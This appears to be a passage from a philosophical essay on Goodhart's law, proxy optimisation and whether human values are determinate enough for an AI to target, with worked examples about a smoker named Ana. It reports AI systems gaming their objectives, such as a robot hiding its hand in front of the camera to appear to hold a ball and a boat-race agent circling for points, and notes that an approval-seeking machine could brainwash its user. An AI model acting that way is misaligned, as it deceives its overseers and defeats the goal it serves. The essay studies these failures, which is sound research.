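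Suppose a father knows exactly what his smoke does to his daughter's asthma, doesn't care, and has no deeper commitment that counts against smoking in her bedroom. An anti-realist who synthesised his values would give his daughter's health no weight. A realist who treated his indifference as a mistake would correct it and give her health some weight. A more careful realist would agree with the anti-realist about what the father values, but would separately restrict what a machine serving him could do. Anti-realists can add such restrictions too, because they have values of their own, and Armstrong suggests removing people's wishes to harm others before combining different people's functions. But that step might not remove mere indifference. If a machine served only the father and had no other restriction, it would help him smoke in her bedroom if it used the anti-realist's synthesis, and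 might refuse if it used the corrected one.

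## Whether a definition of value can survive strong optimisation without true values to match

A machine that only reminds Ana to buy nicotine gum can do little harm with a slightly wrong utility function. A more capable machine could search through millions of drugs, treatments and ways of arranging her life for whichever scores highest. Under Goodhart's law, a search this strong tends to find options that score well without serving the goal. But if Ana has no definite values before someone defines them, it is unclear what the score could fail to match.

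### Definitions that hold up

John Wentworth argues in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) that some definitions withstand any amount of optimisation. He begins with a simple plan for safe AI, in which people label outcomes good or bad and developers train a machine to produce the good ones. The machine would learn to produce whatever looks good to the people labelling. It might also learn a goal that matches their labels only in familiar circumstances, much as natural selection favoured people who had descendants, yet people now use condoms. Either fault may do little damage until the machine searches hard for a high score.

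Wentworth illustrates this with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded it for the number of nails it made, and it produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. They switched to rewarding the total weight, and it made nails like lumps of steel.

Wentworth disputes the common conclusion that every measure eventually fails in this way, and gives an example from secure electronics. Engineers who worry that a device leaks its secrets by radio might ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the secret data. Correlation detects only straight-line relationships, so an eavesdropper could still learn something from more complicated statistics. If the signal instead has zero mutual information with the data, no eavesdropper can learn anything from it, however hard they try.

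A small example shows the difference. Let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the device emit Y = X². The correlation is zero because the cases −1 and 1 cancel out, but anyone who receives a 0 knows that the secret is 0. The mutual information is

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))], summed over all x and y,

which comes to about 0.92 of the 1.58 bits in the secret. Wentworth calls a definition like zero mutual information a true name.

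One reader objected that no physical device has exactly zero mutual information with its surroundings, and that nobody could confirm it from a finite sample. Two unrelated coins may both land heads, heads, tails. Wentworth answered that small inaccuracies are harmless if they stay small everywhere. Suppose a stand-in *u*′ is always within ε of the utility function *u*. Let *a*′ be the best option according to *u*′ and *a*\* the best according to *u*. Then

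*u*(*a*′) ≥ *u*′(*a*′) − ε ≥ *u*′(*a*\*) − ε ≥ *u*(*a*\*) − 2ε,

so optimising the stand-in costs at most 2ε. On this account, Goodhart's law causes trouble when an approximation is good where somebody checked it and bad somewhere else. Another reader added that a true name does not protect engineers from leaks they never thought of, such as the vibrations of the device.

Wentworth would like a true name for human values, "insofar as such a thing exists". Failing that, he would accept a pointer to them, meaning something that generates the right answer without anyone writing it down. For example, nobody has a formula for a good nail, but competitive markets and reputations still lead to good nails because makers of bad ones lose customers. He also suggests finding true names for substitutes, such as doing what a person means.

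A market in cigarettes works similarly, since it reliably supplies what smokers will pay for. Wentworth accepts that a market stops pointing at value if buyers are too irrational. But whether Ana is irrational when she buys cigarettes depends on what she values, so nobody can tell from the market whether she is.

Charlie Steiner doubted that even a pointer to human values would be neat, because the way he sorts his own intuitions into real values and mere biases is messy. Wentworth replied that most things look messy until someone finds the right concept. As a student, he thought biology was inherently messy, but he later decided he was completely wrong.

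Steven Byrnes raised a different difficulty. All of a person's present preferences are easy to point at, but they conflict, and what a machine should do with them is partly a normative question. If the machine asks her, she may not know. If it does whatever she will approve of afterwards, it has an incentive to brainwash her.

Byrnes's objection seems harder to answer. People already agreed on what a leak was before anyone defined mutual information, so they could check the definition against eavesdroppers. We could similarly check a proposed true name for Ana's values against her clear dread of lung disease. But there may be no fact about how she weighs health against smoking that we could check it against.

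### What the usual model takes for granted

Most formal accounts of Goodhart's law begin with a goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, write the simplest case as

M = G + N,

where M is the measure, G the goal and N random noise. Suppose G and N are independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. Half the variance of M then comes from the goal, so the expected value of G for an option that measures *m* is *m*/2. If a treatment for Ana scores 4, its expected value to her is only 2, because a score that high usually owes something to luck.

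This is disappointing, but choosing the top score is still the right decision, because an expected value of 2 is higher than that of any treatment that scored below 4. Mistakes become likely when some options are harder to measure than others. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, gives the example of a raffle whose prizes are a book worth 10 and many widgets worth 1 each. The chooser's estimates have a standard deviation of 1 for the book and 4 for each widget. With 100 widgets, there is about a 71% chance that the chooser estimates at least one of them to be worth more than 10. The more widgets there are, the more likely the chooser is to pick one over the book.

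The shape of the noise also matters. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that in the bell-curve case, a high score usually combines a fairly good option with fairly good luck, because an extreme amount of either is very unlikely. Suppose instead that the measurement is exact except that one trial in a thousand is faulty and adds 10 points. Nearly all treatments that score 8 or more then do so because of faulty trials, since hardly any has a true value that high. The expected true value of these high scorers is about 0.06, barely better than that of a treatment picked at random.

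Manheim and Garrabrant describe three other ways a measure can fail. A search may reach extreme conditions where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The person using the measure may break the relationship by intervening, like a teacher who raises test scores by changing the marks. Or other people may exploit the measure, as in the story of colonial officials in India who offered a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed them.

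In all of these cases, the goal exists independently of the measure. If Ana has no definite ranking of health and smoking, there is no G for this part of her life, and no fact about how much of a score is noise. *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book, a textbook on training AI with human feedback, describes a practical version of this problem. Developers fit a single score to people's comparisons, relying on a theorem about preferences that obey certain axioms. The lecture says the comparisons satisfy essentially none of these axioms, because people's preferences drift, depend on context and have several dimensions.

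One way around the gap is to define failure by hindsight. According to *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a Goodhart failure occurs when the result of a change disappoints us and we then see that we should have acted differently. This definition requires us to have preferences about results, but not a complete utility function. But it would miss some of the worst cases, such as the app that encouraged Ana to smoke and left her approving of the change.

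### How much truth Goodhart's law needs

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced a model in 2020 in which the world has several features, such as how healthy or happy people are, each with a lowest possible value. Resources are limited, and a machine maximises a proxy that counts only some of the features. This eventually pushes every omitted feature down to its minimum, because as long as one is above its minimum, the machine can lower it and use the freed resources for something the proxy counts.

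Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), asks when this makes things worse overall. In his example, true utility is the sum of two features, *x* and *y*, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. Suppose *x* is Ana's fitness and *y* is her time with friends. Her utility is highest, at about 6.64, when *x* and *y are* both about 3.32. An app that maximises only her fitness would leave her with *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0.

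| Where Ana starts | Total at the start | Total once the app has maximised fitness |
|---|---|---|
| *x* = 3, *y* = 3 | 6 | 4.25 |
| *x* = 2, *y* = 2 | 4 | 4.25 |

Either way, the app leaves her well short of the best total, but it makes her worse off than before only if she starts at 3 and 3. Neth therefore proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when the proxy omits some feature that is now above its minimum and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. If it holds, maximising the proxy eventually does harm.

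Neth also works out how much each condition assumes about true utility. The condition Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used requires a utility function that is unique except for scale, and it excludes any function with a limit on how bad things can get. Actual Balance depends only on how outcomes are ordered, and the order need not be complete.

Goodhart's law can therefore apply to Ana even if she has no single true utility function. Suppose her admissible functions have the form *x* + *ky* and differ in *k*, the weight of time with friends. She starts with *x* = 3 and *y* = 3, so the app leaves her worse off when 3 + 3*k* is more than 4.25, or when *k* is above about 0.42. If *k* is above this threshold in every admissible function, the app harms her on all of them. The argument still requires facts about Ana that exclude lower weights, so it supports partial determinacy and does not help someone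 who holds the construction view.

The results concern the long run and do not show how soon the harm begins. Neth considers several remedies and finds problems with each. Requiring a machine to have coherent preferences is not enough, because a coherent machine could still kill everyone. Designers could keep changing the proxy to include whatever matters most at the time, but they would have to measure how much each feature matters, and they use proxies because they can't measure that.

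A more modest remedy, which Neth calls chill optimisation, is to stop when things start getting worse and look for a better proxy. This requires someone to notice the decline, which may come late or have another cause. Ana's verdict would be the obvious warning sign, but if Kanwal and Tran are right that people form preferences through interaction, the treatment could change her verdict as well as her life.

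### Comparing one account of a person with another

Steiner tries to do without true values. In his *Reducing Goodhart* sequence, which he began in 2021 and later rewrote, he calls the usual picture Absolute Goodhart because it compares a machine's values with fixed true ones. This makes the target a single point, so any miss looks disastrous. He thinks people find the picture persuasive because the best-known examples involve goals that nobody disputes.

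In one of his examples, trainers gave dolphins a fish for each piece of rubbish they brought out of the pool. The dolphins hoarded rubbish and tore it into smaller pieces. The trainers obviously wanted a clean pool, and we can say so without finding a utility function in their heads. We can predict what the trainers do far better by supposing that they wanted a clean pool than by supposing that they wanted small pieces of rubbish.

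Steiner calls a preference competent if modelling someone as having it predicts her behaviour well in many situations without making the model too complicated. One rough measure is the number of bits the model saves in predicting her behaviour, minus the number needed to describe the model. A woman who has only ever received one banana at a time may still competently prefer two, if that preference explains how she reacts to getting one. If her stated preference depended on which arguments she heard first, it would be less competent.

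Ana competently prefers not to have lung disease, and nothing else about her conflicts with this preference, so Steiner would call it one-sided. Her wish to quit and her liking for cigarettes both help predict her behaviour, but they conflict with each other. Her opinion of the pill would not be competent if it depended on who described the pill to her.

Competence measures how useful a preference is for predicting Ana, which may differ from how much it matters to her. People can care deeply about something they are still confused about. A machine might also produce results so strange that people have no competent preferences about them, and therefore none for it to violate. Steiner thinks people could still object to how the machine had modelled them, so he adds meta-preferences about how they want to be understood.

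Under Relative Goodhart, Steiner's alternative, making the world extremely good according to one model of a person's values often makes it bad according to other reasonable models. A machine can also go wrong by settling conflicts among a person's preferences in a way that person would reject. Steiner likes both dancing and sugar, for example, but a machine that kept him at home eating sugar would have misunderstood him. Finally, a machine might change the world so much that nobody in it behaves like someone with preferences. In *Goodhart*, the last post of the sequence, Steiner denies that a wonderful future is hidden among such strange possibilities, because he thinks the idea of human preferences stops applying there.

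This account depends heavily on which models of Ana count as "reasonable", because whatever a machine does, somebody could write down a model of her that condemns it. Steiner chooses models by how well they predict her, how simple they are and whether she would want someone to see her that way, but the machine has to infer that last preference by modelling her too. He accepts this circularity and that where the machine ends up depends partly on where it starts. Relative Goodhart is useful if facts about Ana exclude most bad models of her, which makes it close to the partly determinate view.

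Steiner's approach also has to account for people misjudging what a machine has done. In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot to pick up a ball by asking people to judge video clips, and it learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the ball. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modelling what evaluators believe a system is doing, so that a machine can interpret their feedback better. If Ana praised a machine because she thought it had given her gum when it had given her a powerful sedative, the machine should conclude that she likes gum. This could correct for her factual mistake, but it would not reveal how she weighs ease against health.

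### Two functions that agree up to a point

An invented example can test what happens when two reasonable models separate. Suppose a drug reduces craving, and Ana can take any dose *x* from 0 upwards. Up to a dose of 10 it affects only her craving for cigarettes, but beyond that it also dulls her appetite for food, music and company. Two utility functions fit everything true of her:

- U₁(*x*) = *x* at every dose, so the less she craves anything, the better.
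- U₂(*x*) = *x* up to 10 and 20 − *x* beyond, so losing her other desires makes her life worse.

If the largest available dose is 10, that dose is the best choice under both functions, so it doesn't matter which one the machine uses. If doses go up to 100, the choice depends on how the machine handles the disagreement between them.

| Rule | Dose | U₁ | U₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise U₁ | 100 | 100 | −80 |
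| Maximise U₂ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Maximise the worse of the two scores | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Maximise their equal average | any from 10 to 100 | 10 to 100 | 10 to −80 |
| Maximise an average with 51% on U₁ | 100 | 100 | −80 |
| Minimise the largest possible loss | 55 | 55 | −35 |

Above a dose of 10, the equally weighted average is (*x* + 20 − *x*)/2 = 10, so no dose scores better than another. With 51% of the weight on U₁, the average is 9.8 + 0.02*x*, which rises up to the maximum dose. With 49%, it is 10.2 − 0.02*x*, and the machine would choose 10.

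Someone who believes in a unique referent will say that at least one of these functions is wrong about Ana and that the machine should find out which. Going from 10 to 11 would lose only one point if U₂ is right, so a cautious trial might be worthwhile. The trial might not settle the matter, because a drug that dulls her desires could also dull her objections. And if both functions are admissible, a trial has no further fact to reveal, though it could still give her a new opinion.

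As Armstrong hopes, the designer's choices matter little for doses up to 10. With the wider range, however, moving two percentage points of weight from one function to the other changes the dose from 10 to 100. Close agreement in familiar cases is therefore weak evidence that a class of constructions will agree under strong optimisation, because they must also agree about the options a more powerful machine could create.

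Steiner recommends restraint where reasonable models disagree. He imagines ten models of someone's tastes. Nine rate a strange meal 2 out of 10 and one rates it 1,000. The average is 101.8, so a machine that averaged the models would choose the strange meal over one that all ten rated 8. Steiner would instead give more weight to the pessimistic models. He thinks this extra weight makes no sense if one model is the true one and we just don't know which, because averaging by probability would then be correct.

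That last claim seems too strong. A person who believes in true values can also distrust an estimate of 1,000, since estimates are usually least reliable far from the evidence, and a good statistical method would shrink such an estimate. Steiner adds a reason to hold back even after all the evidence has been collected.

Restraint also requires choosing how to compare the scores. Maximising the worse score selects a dose of 10 in the table, but the zero of a utility function is arbitrary. Adding 200 to every U₂ score would make U₁ the worse score at every dose up to 100, and the same rule would then select 100. Minimising the largest possible loss avoids this problem, but it selects 55, which is not very restrained. Steiner acknowledges that comparing preferences across models is an unsolved problem.

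It works better to use Ana's present situation, no treatment, as the baseline for both functions. Every dose between 0 and 20 scores higher than no treatment on both, whatever their scales, and every dose below 10 scores lower on both than a dose of 10. A machine seeking an improvement on both functions would therefore choose a dose of at least 10 but less than 20. If U₁ is right, this caution gives up more than 80 points.

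The rule is stricter than the earlier test for determinate misalignment, which ruled out an action only if some single alternative was better on every admissible function. A dose of 100 passes that test because U₁ ranks it first. To forbid it, the designer has to decide that a drastic change must be acceptable on every admissible function, while leaving things alone need not be. That is another normative assumption, though Ana might well endorse it. The rule also depends on keeping bad models out of the set. If someone added a function on which every increase in the dose is bad, only a dose of 0 would be allowed.

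A designer can also limit the search. An AI trained to maximise its score in a boat race learned to circle endlessly, hitting the same three bonuses while its boat burned. Score worked much better as a goal in Breakout, where the AI learned to play well because the game contained no perverse way to score. Steiner says this success would be hard to repeat in the wider world, which has many more perverse solutions.

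A quantiliser limits a search by ranking ordinary options and picking at random from, say, the best tenth. No option becomes more than ten times as likely as before, so an accident with a one-in-a-million chance would have at most a one-in-100,000 chance. If people ordinarily took doses spread evenly between 0 and 10, Ana would get a dose between 9 and 10. The method depends little on which function is right, but Steiner points out that it is too weak for problems people find hard, and that repeating it makes the optimisation stronger again.

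### Replies to Steiner and to the fear of small errors

Adam Shimi treats Goodhart's law as an impossibility result, and so warns that the difficulty may get worse without true values. Someone proving that a task is impossible can assume the best conditions, which here means assuming that true values exist.

This reply works only if the task stays the same. Matching a single true function is hard, and pointless if none exists. Steiner aims instead at what he calls a "fuzzy blob of values", which is a larger target. In the drug example, a machine that had to match U₂ exactly would choose 10, while one that only had to improve on both functions could choose any dose above 0 and below 20. But Shimi is right that giving up on true values does not make proxies safe. Neth's condition can hold for every admissible function, and a machine would then do harm as judged by any of them.

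Turner doubts that small errors in a machine's values always lead to disaster. He cares about his brother, presumably imperfectly. If strong optimisation turned imperfect care into catastrophe, his brother should dread Turner becoming much more intelligent, which Turner finds plainly false. In a dialogue he wrote in 2022, an imagined Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that evolution built people to care about their relatives, and that people don't search hard enough to bring out the worst errors. Turner answers that evolution explains where this kind of care came from but not how it works. He also says he wouldn't rate a trillion plans and carry out the top-rated one, because he knows this is a bad way to decide. He later called the essay's presentation somewhat confused, though its main question still seems a good one.

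Turner is right when the error stays below ε for every option, because by Wentworth's inequality the machine's choice is then at most 2ε worse than the best option, however hard it searches. But U₁ and U₂ agree on every dose Ana already knows and still differ by 180 points at a dose of 100. Similarly, Turner's care for his brother is evidence about the choices he can now imagine, and a far more intelligent Turner would have others. His care also affects which plans he looks for and how he decides between them, though. If a machine avoided searching for extreme scores, as Turner does, it might never consider a dose of 100, and its errors there might never matter.

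Byrnes questioned whether restraint is always possible. He told Steiner that sometimes every option lies outside past experience, because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. The two agreed that options chosen precisely because they make someone's judgements strange are a bad guide to her values. Steiner would trust a good machine to look at such options and stay away from them.

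Suppose the drug came only in doses of 40 and 100 and Ana had to take one. The functions disagree about both doses, and U₂ scores them −20 and −80. A machine could choose 40 as the less extreme, but if U₁ is right, she would be 60 points worse off than with 100. In reality, she could also refuse the drug, but refusing has consequences too. If a machine kept her away from everything unfamiliar, she would probably go on smoking, with a growing risk of lung disease. A treatment unlike anything she has tried might be safer according to every admissible function.
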